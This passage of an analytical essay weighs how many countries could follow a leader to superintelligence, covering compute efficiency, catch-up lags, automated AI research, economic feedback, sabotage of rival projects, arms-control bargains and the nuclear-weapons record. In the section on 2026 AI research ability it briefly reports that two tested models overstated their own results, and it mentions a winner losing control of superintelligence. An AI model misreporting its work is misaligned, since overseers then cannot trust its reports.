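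Another problem is that reasoning models need less training compute to reach a given score but more inference compute. The smaller Qwen model in Scher's comparison cost more to run than its predecessor because it produced much longer answers. Scher considers this unimportant for judging whether a criminal could misuse a model, because a single task is still cheap. The extra cost matters more for a country that wants to run millions of copies.

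Distillation can cut training compute. In one early case that Epoch AI describes, a distilled model kept 97 per cent of the original model's capabilities while using 3 per cent of the original's training compute. The usual accounts count only the small model's compute, not the large one's. Ho, Denain and colleagues therefore tried to exclude distilled models. Scher included them, arguing that followers will use existing models if they can. That is the right choice for a follower with access to the leader's model, but it makes the result a poor guide for anyone without access.

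The most fundamental objection is that some gains depend on scale. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues at MIT FutureTech, 2025) compared the Transformer with the LSTM, the older type of network it replaced. The Transformer needed about an eighth of the LSTM's compute to reach a modest level of performance, and about a twenty-ninth to reach a higher level. The paper extrapolates a gain of several hundredfold at the scale of 2023 models.

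Suppose a developer adopted the Transformer in 2017 and then only built larger models. Its efficiency relative to LSTMs would appear to improve every year, although its algorithms never changed. The compute needed for any fixed capability would have fallen once, when the Transformer arrived, and then stayed the same, so a follower that also had the Transformer would gain nothing from the apparent progress. Gundlach and colleagues find that the efficiency of a series of ever-larger modern models improves by about 63 per cent a year when measured against LSTMs but does not improve when measured against ordinary Transformers.

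The remaining gains could be small. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that efficiency grew about 2.1-fold a year from 2012 to 2023 for developers who kept increasing their compute. For tiny training runs of 10¹⁶ operations, the gain over a decade may have been only 20-fold, or about 1.35-fold a year. At that rate, a follower with a tenth of the leader's compute would wait almost eight years to repeat an advance. Using an earlier version of the same results, Forethought calculates that holding compute at 10¹⁸ operations lengthens efficiency's doubling time from about seven months to 13, which makes *g* about 1.9. Nearly all of that efficiency gain comes from the switch to the Transformer.

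Byrnes offers a rough check from outside these experiments. *nanochat*, a small open-source model, matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests and costs $73 to train, a 600-fold fall from about $43,000 for GPT-2 seven years earlier. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Byrnes guesses that sixfold came from cheaper hardware, eightfold from better data and the rest from better algorithms and engineering. By that estimate, the training cost would have fallen 100-fold in seven years without cheaper hardware, or about 1.9-fold a year.

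These low figures may not apply to frontier models. Gundlach and colleagues experimented on very small models and extrapolated a long way, and they did not test later-stage training or run their own experiments on data. Epoch AI also notes that capabilities improved a lot in the year before its essay, although training compute grew little. Better data could probably explain this improvement, which is hard to attribute to scale. So a follower might still see fast gains, but they would depend on getting similar data, by paying for it or generating it with a strong model.

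### A check against the measured lag

China's actual lag is a rough test of the formula. Epoch AI finds that since 2023 Chinese models have trailed American ones by seven months on average. If Chinese developers have about a tenth of the compute of their American rivals, a seven-month lag requires *gh* to be 10^(12/7), or about 52. If the followers' compute did not grow, *g* alone would have to be that high.

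The followers' compute has probably grown quickly, however. Epoch AI guesses that the overall gap between American and Chinese companies has not changed much, which would mean both sides grew at similar rates. In November 2026 Epoch AI reported that spending on compute was rising about fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI. If the followers' compute grew fourfold too, *g* would be about 13, close to the best guesses above.

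This agreement is weaker than it looks, because the measured lag has varied from four to 14 months, which implies values of *gh* from 1,000 down to about 7. Even the historical *g* of 3, combined with fourfold growth in Chinese compute, would produce a lag of 11 months, which is within the range. But if *g* had been 3 and Chinese compute had not grown, the lag would have been over two years, so that combination is hard to believe.

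The tenfold gap is also uncertain because it comes from companies' spending on compute, which covers experiments and serving customers as well as training their best models. Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu combined. Epoch AI finds that experiments take most of the compute spending at AI laboratories, and that MiniMax and Zhipu also spend much more on experiments than on final training runs.

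If the leader put 10 per cent of its compute into its best model and the follower put 30 per cent of its compute into its own, a tenfold gap in spending would be only a 3.3-fold gap in training compute. A seven-month lag would then require *gh* of about 8 instead of 52. The best model is also not always the one trained with the most compute. The gap between individual models can still be large. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek's R1 took 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train and guesses that OpenAI's o1, which R1 nearly matched within months, took ten times as many.

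The same gains do not necessarily let a follower overtake the leader. If both benefit equally from a new technique, a tenfold gap in compute remains tenfold. Epoch AI thinks distillation helps followers more than leaders and narrows the gap several-fold, but doubts that it makes up for having a tenth of the compute.

### Falling prices are a different measure

The price customers pay to use AI is also falling, and people often confuse this with the fall in training compute. Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score was falling about 13-fold a year. That rate is close to some estimates of *g*, but it measures prices, which also fall because chips get cheaper, companies compete and developers replace large models with small distilled ones.

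*The Price of Progress* (2025) tries to separate these causes. It finds that the price of a given level of performance fell five- to tenfold a year. After limiting the comparison to open-weight models to reduce the effect of competition, and removing the gains from hardware, it attributes a fall of about threefold a year to better algorithms. Of these causes, only better algorithms would help a follower that already had the weights, by letting it run more copies on the same chips. Any price cut helps a country that only rents the leader's system, but doesn't bring it closer to training its own.

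### After a secret breakthrough

Researchers measured *g* while ideas and models were easy to get. Companies published papers and released weights, and anyone could pay to query the leading systems and train on the answers. Scher gives two reasons why catching up can be faster than progress at the frontier: a strong model can generate training data for smaller ones, and its existence shows others that the goal is possible. If the leader kept its model secret, followers couldn't train on its output, and they would know the goal was possible only if they learned that the model existed.

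Secrecy could also make the initial gap larger. If the leader's secret method is worth *m* times as much compute, a follower that uses only public methods needs *mC* operations at first. Its wait becomes ln(*m*/*f*) / ln(*g*) if its compute does not grow. A value of 10 for *m* is plausible, since Epoch AI credits early reasoning models with roughly a tenfold gain on some tests.

That turns a tenfold gap into a hundredfold one for a follower with a tenth of the leader's compute. The follower would wait about 50 months at *g* = 3. At *g* = 2 it would wait more than six and a half years, which is outside the five-year window. If it had the method and *g* were 20, it would wait nine months.

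All this assumes that public methods could eventually produce superintelligence with enough compute. If they could not, a follower would have to rediscover the leader's method or get it from the leader before the formula applied.

If the breakthrough is the automation of AI research, *g* could also rise sharply for whoever has the automated researchers. Tadepalli models whether better software alone, with a fixed number of chips and human researchers, could make AI progress accelerate without limit. Progress does so in 49 per cent of simulations, though Tadepalli warns against reading this as a probability. In the central case, each doubling of total research effort makes AI about 2.1 times as efficient, barely more than the twofold gain needed to keep progress accelerating. A follower with a stolen copy of the automated researchers would also speed up, but with a tenth of the leader's chips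 it could run only about a tenth as many of them.

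## Whether a lead would last and whether followers would be stopped

If AI takes over the work of improving AI, seven months could bring more progress than several earlier years did. A seven-month lag could then leave a follower so far behind that the leader might be able to stop it from ever reaching superintelligence.

### AI that improves its own software

Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, ask what would happen if AI could do every task in AI research while the number of chips stayed fixed. All progress would then come from software, meaning everything except hardware, including algorithms, training data and the tools around a model. Better software speeds up research by letting the same chips do the work of more researchers, but improvements also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones.

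In their toy example, one artificial researcher writes one paper a month, and two papers are enough to double efficiency. After two months, the same chips can run two researchers. If the next doubling takes three papers, they finish it in a month and a half, and later doublings come even faster. In theory, progress becomes infinite after eight months. But if the second doubling takes six papers and the third takes 18, the first three doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress slows.

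Whether progress accelerates depends on *r*, the number of times software doubles when the total research effort so far doubles. Each doubling takes 2^(1/*r* − 1) times as long as the one before, so progress accelerates if *r* is above 1 and slows if it is below 1. At *r* = 0.7 each doubling takes 35 per cent longer than the last, and at *r* = 3 it takes 37 per cent less time.

For image recognition, the best estimate of *r* is 1.4, with a range of 0.8 to 2.4. Central estimates for other fields range from 0.8 for computer chess to 3.5 for programs that solve logic puzzles. Eth and Davidson raise their overall guess to between 1 and 4 because these figures leave out new capabilities and improvements made after the main training run. They then lower it to between 0.5 and 2 because researchers made the historical gains while their computing power was growing. Tadepalli's central estimate, that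 doubling research effort makes AI 2.1 times as efficient, corresponds to an *r* of about 1.07.

The lower half of the 0.5 to 2 range seems more likely for today's methods. The MIT experiments suggest that many past gains came from methods that help more at larger scale, and a fixed stock of chips would rule out most further gains of that kind. Eth and Davidson recognise this problem but still think acceleration is fairly likely.

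A fixed stock of chips also limits how many experiments researchers can run at once. More efficient algorithms would reduce the compute each experiment needs, and small experiments can sometimes replace large ones. OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its compute. But if researchers can test the most important ideas only at full scale, millions of artificial researchers might spend most of their time waiting for results.

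Training time is another limit, since a leading model can take months to train. Eth and Davidson suggest using some of each efficiency gain to shorten training. For example, a 30-fold gain could cut training time to a third and still leave a tenfold gain for building a better model. They expect training time to delay acceleration rather than prevent it.

The first automated researchers might also be very slow. If a system needs thousands of seconds to do what an expert does in one, ten million copies would do the work of only a few thousand experts. A country that stole a copy but had few chips would then gain little at first.

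### How a seven-month lag becomes a large gap

Eth and Davidson estimate that AI software currently doubles in efficiency about every six months. At that rate, a leader seven months ahead has software about 2.2 times as efficient as a follower's. They suggest that full automation might initially cut the doubling time to a month or two.

The table assumes that the first doubling takes one month, and that the follower has as many chips as the leader, automates its research seven months later and copies nothing.

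| *r* | Gap when the follower automates its research | Gap seven months later |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 17-fold | 3.5-fold |
| 1 | 128-fold | 128-fold |
| 3 | As large as the chips allow | None, if both have reached the same limit |

At *r* = 3, the time per doubling would fall to zero in less than three months. In practice, *r* would fall as software approached some physical limit. The follower would then reach the same limit, perhaps less than a year after the leader automated its research. So the leader could have an overwhelming advantage for several months and then lose it, unless it used those months to get more chips or stop the follower.

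These figures measure efficiency, which does not translate directly into intelligence or military power. They also assume equal numbers of chips, and a follower with fewer would fall further behind.

### What AI researchers could do in 2026

By late 2026, AI systems had become good at choosing experiments but still struggled to come up with important new methods. *TasteVal* (Jaffe, Sherburn and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models chose experiments on eight open-ended AI research tasks. The model being tested designed the experiments and drew conclusions from the results, while a fixed coding agent ran the experiments. Claude Opus 5.5 used experimental compute 2.3 times as efficiently as the best attempt on each task by any of 24 human experts. AI models' efficiency on this measure had doubled about every three months since December 2025.

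If researchers learn 2.3 times as much from each experiment, they need fewer chips to make the same progress, which would ease the shortage of chips for experiments. However, someone had already chosen the tasks, and deciding which problems are worth studying may be harder.

Epoch AI's October 2026 study is less encouraging for automation. It tested whether models could invent a training method as good as a recent human one they had not seen. With thousands of dollars of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 per cent of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 per cent. Both models also overstated their results. Two newer models did better, but they already knew of the method, so their scores are weaker evidence that they can invent one.

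Peter Kirgis and colleagues found a similar weakness in July 2026. MINT Research's *Evaluations and Measurement* (2026) describes how they gave agents six days, access to chips and thousands of dollars for computing to work on the central questions of two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the original researchers rejected both results.

The work also includes judging proposals. Anthropic built a test from 92 pairs of AI safety research proposals and estimates that human researchers agree with the test's answers 77 per cent of the time. Claude Fable 5 scored 60 per cent at its highest effort setting, only slightly better than guessing.

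These results suggest that AI had not fully automated AI research by late 2026. They do not show that full automation is far off, because the efficiency measured in *TasteVal* was rising quickly and the other studies tested models at a single point in time. A leader could also gain a lot from partial automation, in which humans choose the problems and AI does most of the rest.

### Decisive economic advantage

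A lead might also last because it makes the leader richer, so the leader can buy more chips and improve its AI further. *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a RAND report (Sytsma, 2026), models this process for two countries or blocs. A decisive economic advantage exists when this feedback keeps widening the gap, so that the follower can no longer restore the balance through its own policies.

The model tracks how far ahead the leader is in technology quality, use of AI across its economy, and hardware. Some versions also include a gap in other capital, such as factories. Better technology leads to wider use, and wider use produces experience that improves the technology. Both raise the leader's income, and it can spend the extra money on hardware.

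Let *x* be the technology gap and *z* the gap in use, both on a logarithmic scale. Once the initial head start is over, and if hardware is plentiful,

rate of change of *x* = *ax* + *βz*

rate of change of *z* = *ρx* + *cz*.

Here *β* measures how much use improves technology, and *ρ* measures how much better technology increases use. *a* and *c* are the rates at which each gap would grow by itself, and they are negative if copying shrinks the gap. For instance, if *a* is −0.14, copying alone halves the technology gap in about five years. A positive *a* means that better AI speeds up its own improvement enough to outweigh copying.

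The gaps close if *a* + *c* is negative and *ac* is greater than *βρ*. In one of Sytsma's examples, *a* and *c* are both −0.25, *β* is 0.05 and *ρ* is 0.1. The follower catches up because *ac* is 0.0625 and *βρ* is 0.005. In another example, *a* and *c* are both −0.2, and *β* and *ρ* are both 0.9. Copying is still fairly fast, but the gaps widen because *ac* is 0.04 and *βρ* is 0.81.

A chip shortage may not help the follower. It limits how widely the leader can use its AI, but the leader can spend its higher income on more chips. The gaps can widen when *βμ* is greater than *a*(*d* + *μ*), where *μ* measures this reinvestment and *d* measures how fast the hardware gap fades by itself. When chips are plentiful, slow investment in other capital delays the widening but does not prevent it.

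Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations of 20 years each, with head starts of three months to two years and random values for the other quantities. The gap closed in about 21 per cent of runs. In 51 per cent, the leader's income grew to at least 100 times the follower's. In the remaining 28 per cent, the balance was unstable but the gap never reached that size, and after 20 years the leader's income averaged about 1.3 times the follower's.

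A longer head start made extreme gaps more common but barely changed how often the gaps closed. When investment responded quickly, the share of runs with a 100-fold gap rose from 46 per cent with a three-month head start to 62 per cent with a two-year one. The share in which the gaps closed stayed between 20 and 22 per cent.

These shares are not probabilities for the real world. Sytsma drew *a* evenly from −0.30 to 0.50, so a technological lead reinforced itself from the start in about five-eighths of the runs. Those runs made up 96 per cent of the ones that reached a 100-fold gap. The upper limit of 0.50 combines Eth and Davidson's estimates with a guess that the leader would keep a quarter of its extra speed despite copying by others. If that guess is too high, extreme gaps are much less likely than in the simulations.

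The 100-fold gap took about ten years on average to develop in the self-reinforcing runs and longer in the others, which puts both outside the five-year window. The model also measures only how far apart the two sides are, so a follower with a hundredth of the leader's income could still have built a superintelligence. A decisive economic advantage therefore does not directly reduce the number of countries that build one, although it could help the leader stop followers.

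Sytsma also tested policies the follower could adopt once the leader's income reached five times its own. "Full-stack denial" restricts the leader's access to advanced chips and slows its expansion of hardware. "Ecosystem containment" limits the spread of the leader's AI in other markets, for example through technical standards and rules on government purchases. The table gives the share of 100-fold gaps that each policy prevented within 20 years.

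| Policy | Strength | Technology reinforces its own lead | Other cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full-stack denial | Weak | 3% | 30% |
| Full-stack denial | Medium | 6% | 68% |
| Full-stack denial | Strong | 12% | 93% |
| Ecosystem containment | Weak | 0.3% | 10% |
| Ecosystem containment | Medium | 0.6% | 15% |
| Ecosystem containment | Strong | 0.8% | 19% |

Denying the leader chips worked better when it began earlier, and strong denial that began soon enough prevented about a quarter of the extreme gaps even in the self-reinforcing cases. The figures for other cases, however, come from only about 80 runs. A follower also needs some control over the supply of chips to deny them. The United States and its allies might have that control if China were ahead, but China would have much less over American supply.

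The model also assumes that AI can replace human labour perfectly and that people keep control of it. It leaves out trade between the blocs, new alliances and changes in the strength of each feedback over time. Sytsma shows that gaps can still widen if AI replaces labour imperfectly, but the other simplifications could change the results considerably. Trade, for example, might let a follower buy the leader's AI and use it to catch up.

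### Could one country outgrow the rest?

Davidson has also argued, as Sytsma notes, that one country could come to dominate the world through economic growth alone. If AI turns output into more labour, which produces more output, growth might accelerate. A country that stayed a fixed number of years ahead would then become richer and richer relative to the others.

If one economy is 50 per cent larger than another and both grow at 3 per cent a year, the larger one is about 14 years ahead. If growth later speeds up until output doubles every two years, and the smaller economy is still 14 years behind, that lag equals seven doublings and the larger economy is 128 times the size of the smaller one.

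Trade complicates this, because the rest of the world can grow as a bloc. The United States produces about a quarter of world output, so the other countries together could outgrow it if it stopped trading with them. It would probably need more than half of world output to outgrow them without trade. Britain's share rose about eightfold between 1500 and 1900, and a similar rise in American output relative to everyone else's would bring the United States to over 70 per cent. The United States, the European Union and a few other allies together already produce about half.

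Copying is a more serious obstacle to keeping a lead. Much of the labour, machinery and raw material that AI needs is outside the leading country. For example, American companies competing to sell AI services would help German factories make new machines, and German firms would learn from the work. A leader that wanted to outgrow everyone else would have to block many of these profitable sales. This seems possible for a tightly controlled government or a bloc of allies, but unlikely if companies are free to sell.

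Copying might be too slow to matter if only the leader has superintelligence. Suppose its AI develops products 100 times as fast as people could. Human engineers abroad might need months to take one apart and work out how to make it, and by then it would be obsolete. But copying would speed up too if those engineers could use AI nearly as good as the leader's, whether their country had its own system or bought access to one.

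Competing companies would probably sell access to their best systems, because each would lose revenue by refusing. A single national project would have more reason to keep its best system to itself. A follower that bought access would not count as having reached superintelligence, but it could use the system to build its own.

Followers would also have more time if software progress slowed before the leader had built many new factories and robots. They could reach similar AI while they still owned most of the world's physical capital. In an extreme case, a company that started with $1 trillion of machinery and had nine months to surpass the roughly $400 trillion in the rest of the world would have to double its machinery about once a month. Davidson estimates that doubling would take closer to a year just after human-level AI, although superintelligence might shorten that.

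On balance, no country seems likely to outgrow the rest of the world within months just by trading and investing. A leader that wanted to keep others from superintelligence would have to interfere with them.

### Prevention by the leader

A leader could cut off chip supplies, attack data centres with malicious software, buy up most new chips or threaten force. Situational Awareness argues that American leadership is the only realistic way to stop superintelligence from spreading to dangerous actors. If such a policy worked, there could be no followers, or only a few that the leader chose to exempt.

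Prevention would probably reduce the five-year count more than the one-year count. A follower seven months behind may already have the chips, the people and most of the knowledge, and the leader would have little time to agree on a plan and carry it out. A country three years behind would be weaker and easier to stop. If takeoff lasted only a few weeks, however, the leader might be able to stop even the closest follower.

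The leader may be unable to use its AI in this way. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, points out that human-level AI would not automatically give the United States or China geopolitical dominance. The country that built it would have to turn it into wealth, weapons or influence at an acceptable cost, which it might sometimes fail to do. Superintelligence would be better at solving these problems, but it would still need people to trust it, factories to build what it designed and a government willing to act.

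Trying to stop a follower that has nuclear weapons would be especially risky. The American economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's and 1,000 times the size of North Korea's, yet the United States cannot simply dictate to either. A leading country that bombed a nuclear power's data centres would risk retaliation unless it could first disable that power's weapons. Superintelligence might eventually make that possible, but perhaps not before the nearest follower had its own system.

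A leader might also hesitate for political reasons, as the United States did during its monopoly on the atomic bomb. Followers would be preparing too. CNAS recommends that the United States prepare to steal or reverse engineer human-level AI if China builds it first, and rehearse stopping China from doing so. If both governments followed similar advice, neither would gain a secure monopoly by being first.

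Stopping followers is most feasible when the breakthrough needs enormous computing clusters, because the leader would know what to watch and attack. It would be much harder if the method needed little compute and was already public.

### Sabotage before anyone arrives

Rivals could also attack the leading project before it succeeds. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, argue that this threat already exists between major powers and call it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. A state that feared a rival's project might first spy on it, then use insiders or hackers to sabotage the training run. It could also attack the data centre's cooling or power supply and, as a last resort, bomb the site.

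They think defence would be difficult. Building a data centre deep underground could take three to five times as long, and the centre would still be vulnerable to hackers and disloyal staff. A government that expected sabotage might decide not to pursue superintelligence on its own. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, reaches a related result with a simple game between the United States and China. Both would grow fastest if they cooperated, but if the game is played only once, each does better by sabotaging the other.

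As long as sabotage works, no country has superintelligence. Hendrycks and colleagues expect a stalemate that postpones superintelligence but should not last for decades. The delay could raise the eventual count, because both windows start only when someone succeeds. If sabotage delays the leader by a year while its rivals keep working, they may be close behind when it succeeds. Repeated attacks on whoever is ahead could therefore result in several countries reaching superintelligence within a few months of each other. Spying could have the same effect, since an agent who can damage the weights may also be able to steal them.

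The weak point of this strategy is detection. CNAS warns that the emergence of human-level AI may not be sudden or observable. If automated researchers make most of the final progress in software, a rival may see only a data centre that has been running for months. It would risk attacking too early, perhaps over an ordinary commercial project, or too late. A small project based on a new idea might go unnoticed.

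### An agreement to hold back

Governments could instead agree that nobody will build superintelligence. Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that such an agreement would suit the United States and China better than a race. If superintelligence could defeat a nuclear power, a race for it might provoke a war. The winner might also lose control of the system, or a few people in the winning country might use it to seize power at home.

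They describe the choice as a trust dilemma, in which each side prefers to hold back if the other does but would rather race than hold back alone. In their example, each side gets 10 points if both hold back and 1 point if both race. For this to be a trust dilemma, a side that races alone must get 2 points and the other 0, but their table swaps these two payoffs.

Let *q* be a government's estimate of the probability that its rival will hold back. Holding back is worth 10*q* on average, and racing is worth 2*q* + (1 − *q*), or 1 + *q*. Holding back is better if *q* is above one in nine. Imperfect inspections could be enough, because they would only have to make each side moderately confident that the other will hold back.

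The result depends on the payoffs. A government that thought it could control superintelligence and use it safely might value winning alone at more than 10, in which case it would race whatever its rival did. Katzke and Futerman describe a government that builds superintelligence despite a 10 per cent risk of losing control, because it sees a 20 per cent chance that China will build it otherwise. An agreement would have to lower that 20 per cent chance. Hendrycks and colleagues doubt that a voluntary pause could do so, because armed forces want many of the dangerous capabilities.

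*The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a collection from Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, also includes the argument that traditional arms control suits human-level AI poorly. Katzke and Futerman reply that inspectors could look for the very largest data centres, which should be easy to tell apart from most civilian ones. They concede this would be harder if developers could spread training over many sites or needed much less compute.

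That concession matters because the compute needed for a given capability keeps falling, though it would probably fall more slowly if governments also restricted research. Limits on chips alone would not be enough, because even in Eth and Davidson's example with *r* = 0.7, automated researchers improve software about 30-fold in just under a year with no new chips.

An agreement to pause work on superintelligence would keep the number of countries that have it at zero as long as everyone obeyed. If the agreement broke down after several years, more countries would have enough compute to build superintelligence than at the start, and some might do so almost at once. Governments could avoid this by using the pause to set up a joint project.

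### Sharing among allies

A leader could spread superintelligence to other countries by sharing its system, which would be faster than any follower building its own. An ally that received the weights, enough chips and the legal right to use them would have superintelligence as soon as it installed the system, so several allies might have it within weeks. This could happen after any kind of breakthrough, and the allies would not need to understand how the leader had made it.

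The leader has good reasons to rent out access to its system rather than give allies the weights. Each extra copy of the weights gives spies another target, and an ally might later pass the system on or use it against the leader's wishes. Renting out access brings in money and diplomatic support while leaving the leader in control, and it would not increase the number of countries with their own superintelligence.

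Some allies could bargain for more. The Dutch company ASML makes machines that are essential for producing advanced chips, and Taiwan's TSMC makes most of those chips. If the leader needed their help to expand, their governments could ask for an independent copy in return. They would have particularly strong leverage if a second country was about to catch up, since they could threaten to wait a few months and deal with that country instead. The leader could try to replace the suppliers, but even with superintelligence it might need many months to reproduce machines and skills that took years to develop.

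## The record of nuclear weapons and industrial imitation

The atomic bomb is the best-documented case of a decisive technology whose first owner tried to keep it to itself. The United States tested one in July 1945 and the Soviet Union followed 49 months later, so no country followed within one year and one did within five. The table also covers the hydrogen (fusion) bomb, a far more powerful weapon that every builder developed after the atomic bomb. The last column gives the years between a government's decision to build a bomb and its first success. These figures come from *Achieving Nuclear Ambitions*, a study of bomb projects by the political scientist Hymans.

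| Country | First fission bomb | Years behind US | First fusion bomb | Years behind US | Years from decision to first bomb |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1945 | – | 1952 | – | 3 |
| Soviet Union | 1949 | 4 | 1953 or 1955 | 1 or 3 | 4 |
| Britain | 1952 | 7 | 1957 | 5 | 6 |
| France | 1960 | 15 | 1968 | 16 | 6 |
| China | 1964 | 19 | 1967 | 15 | 9 |
| Israel | 1967 to 1973, no confirmed test | 22 to 28 | Unknown | – | 15 |
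| India | 1974 | 29 | 1998, disputed | 46 | 10 |
| South Africa | 1979, no confirmed test | 34 | None | – | 5 |
| Pakistan | About 1990, tested 1998 | 45 or 53 | None | – | 18 |
| North Korea | 2006 or 2009 | 61 or 64 | 2017, by its own account | 65 | 29 |

The fusion bomb spread slightly faster than the fission bomb. The Soviet Union tested a device in August 1953, nine months after the American test, but it drew only part of its power from fusion. The first full Soviet hydrogen bomb came in November 1955. Britain's first real success, in November 1957, came about a week after the five-year window closed. The order of the followers also changed, as China was more than four years behind France with the fission bomb but a year ahead with the fusion bomb.

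Bostrom's *Superintelligence* compares the fission and hydrogen bombs with four other technologies that the superpowers raced to develop, and concludes that lags of a few months to a few years are typical. That range fits the second country to acquire each technology, but his dates show much longer lags for the third.

| Technology | Leader | Lag of the second country | Lag of the third country |
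|---|---|---|---|
| Fission bomb | United States, 1945 | Soviet Union, 49 months | Britain, 7 years |
| Fusion bomb | United States, 1952 | Soviet Union, 36 months | Britain, 5 years |
| Satellite launch | Soviet Union, 1957 | United States, 4 months | France, 8 years |
| Human spaceflight | Soviet Union, 1961 | United States, 1 month | China, 42 years |
| Intercontinental missile | United States, 1959 | Soviet Union, 4 months | Britain, 9 years |
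| Missile with several separately aimed warheads | United States, 1970 | Soviet Union, 60 months | Britain, 9 years |

No third country clearly succeeded within five years in any of the six cases. Counting Britain in the missile row is generous, because it bought its missiles from the United States. The shortest lags had little to do with copying. The United States launched a satellite four months after the Soviet Union because its own programme was already well advanced. A rival can follow within months if it is already working on the same technology, but it needs years if it starts only after learning of the first success.

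### What atomic espionage saved

The Soviet Union had spies inside the American project, and historians usually estimate that they saved it one to two years. In 1951 the US Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy estimated the time saved at 18 months or more. The leaks extended beyond the bomb project. *Notes on Dark Sun*, a summary of Richard Rhodes's history of the hydrogen bomb, reports that an American named Jordan inspected wartime cargo bound for Moscow and said he found secret State Department papers and a map marked Oak Ridge, a Manhattan Project site he had never heard of.

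Even by the low estimate, the first Soviet test without the spies would have come 61 months after the American one. No country would then have followed the United States within five years, whereas the Soviet Union actually did.

The Soviet Union did not save more time because it still had to find uranium and build an industry to process it. Britain knew a great deal from its scientists' work at Los Alamos, the American bomb laboratory, yet it took three years longer than the Soviet Union because it decided to build a bomb later, had less to spend, and lost American cooperation after the war.

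### The Nth Country Experiment

In 1964 the Livermore laboratory in California, which designs American nuclear weapons, tried to find out how far a small country could get toward building a bomb using only public knowledge. The project took its name from "Nth country", analysts' term for the next country to get the bomb. The National Security Archive (2025), a research group that obtains and publishes secret government records, gives the fullest account.

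Livermore asked two physicists who had recently finished their doctorates, David Dobson and David Pipkorn, to produce a credible design for a bomb with a militarily significant yield. A third, Robert Selden, joined in March 1965, and Pipkorn left the next year. They could use the open literature and the laboratory's computers, but not classified information. A committee oversaw them and communicated only in writing, so that its members' facial expressions wouldn't reveal whether they were on the right track.

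The laboratory expected the design work to take a year, but it took about three years and some three person-years of work. The team had a rough design at the end of 1965 and a final one in 1966, which went through a "hypothetical test" in April 1967. The team admitted that they could have finished a simpler type of bomb much sooner. They chose the harder type partly because it was a more interesting problem, and two reviewers remarked that a government in a hurry might not choose a design for that reason.

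A State Department notice called the design workable. Dobson recalled that James Frank, the weapons designer who edited the report, told the team their bomb would have made "a pretty impressive bang", of the same order as Hiroshima.

Wellerstein (2012), a historian of nuclear secrecy, suspects in *Re-examining the The Nth Country Experiment (1967)* that the team's bomb would have been much weaker than expected. Censors have removed most of the official review, but in the surviving fragments the reviewers report that their own calculations disagreed with the team's and that confidence in the expected yield seemed unwarranted. Wellerstein also points out that American and Soviet designers trusted their designs only because they had conducted thousands of test explosions.

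That leaves fairly solid evidence that a few good physicists could reach a plausible bomb design through library research, but almost no evidence about anything else. The physicists named two advantages they had over the wartime scientists at Los Alamos: they knew that a bomb could be built, and they had twenty years of published physics to read. Frank did not think that just any three physicists could have done it, since these were in the top quarter of American PhDs in the field.

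The experiment did not test production, because the team assumed that their country had the factories. Three people could design the bomb, but a country needed an industry to build it. An appendix to the report estimated that a plant to make the bomb's fissile material would cost about $60 million, plus $10 million a year for fuel and several hundred staff.

It also needed tacit knowledge, which people learn from practice and colleagues and can't fully write down. Frank told officials that after the war many people had believed the secret would fit on a few pages, whereas most technical people thought understanding was much harder to pass on than blueprints. The team faced a version of this problem. They believed their fission design was credible without a test, but saw no way to design a credible fusion bomb without one.

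The parallel with AI depends on the kind of breakthrough. If it is an idea that needs little compute, the experiment suggests that followers could reproduce it. They would know it was possible, have a large literature to work from, and be able to test their version by running it, which Dobson and Selden could not do. If the breakthrough comes from scale, the $60 million plant is the better comparison, because a clever design would not make up for a lack of compute.

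Cryptography offers a closer precedent for a secret idea that needs no factory. In the early 1970s, British government cryptographers discovered the main methods of public-key encryption, which lets strangers exchange secret messages without first sharing a key. They kept the methods secret, but academics discovered them independently and published them in 1976 and 1978, so secrecy gave Britain a lead of only a few years.

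### Why later bomb projects took longer

Hymans found that later nuclear weapons projects took longer than earlier ones and succeeded less often. Governments launched 17 serious projects between 1942 and the early 2000s. All seven that began before 1970 succeeded, after about seven years on average. Only three of the ten later ones did, after about 17 years on average, though Iran's outcome was still open when Hymans wrote. If knowledge were the main obstacle, each new project should have been quicker than the last.

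The 17-year average is weak evidence by itself, because it combines South Africa's five years with Pakistan's 18 and North Korea's 29. The failures are more informative. Libya tried for 33 years without getting a weapon, and Iraq spent about a billion dollars and, according to Hymans's *The Threat of Nuclear Proliferation*, produced no highly enriched uranium. Wealth does not explain which countries succeeded, since those that failed were on average richer at the start.

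Hymans blames management for the failure of nuclear weapons projects in states with weak institutions. Their leaders override engineers, play them off against each other and reward loyalty over competence. China narrowly succeeded despite its weak institutions. General Nie Rongzhen, who ran its project, put expertise ahead of political reliability, and his team finished in 1964, three years early. Two years later Mao launched the Cultural Revolution, which sent leading nuclear scientists to work on pig farms. If Nie's team had only kept to schedule, China would probably not have had a bomb for another decade.

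Treaties and inspections could also explain the slowdown, but Hymans replies that inspections were weak until the early 1990s, long after it began. A better objection is that the two groups of countries differ. Most of the industrial states that could have built a bomb quickly had either done so by 1970 or decided not to. West Germany or Japan would surely not have needed 17 years in 1975. So the slowdown reflects which countries were still trying more than how hard the bomb was to build. For superintelligence, this suggests that having money and a government that wants the result is not enough to make a country a likely follower.

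Military strikes on nuclear programs have had mixed results. Israel bombed Iraq's unfinished reactor in 1981. Hymans argues that the reactor posed no real threat and that the attack started Iraq's secret weapons project. An Israeli strike in 2007 seems to have ended Syria's weapons project.

### Forecasts of who would build the bomb

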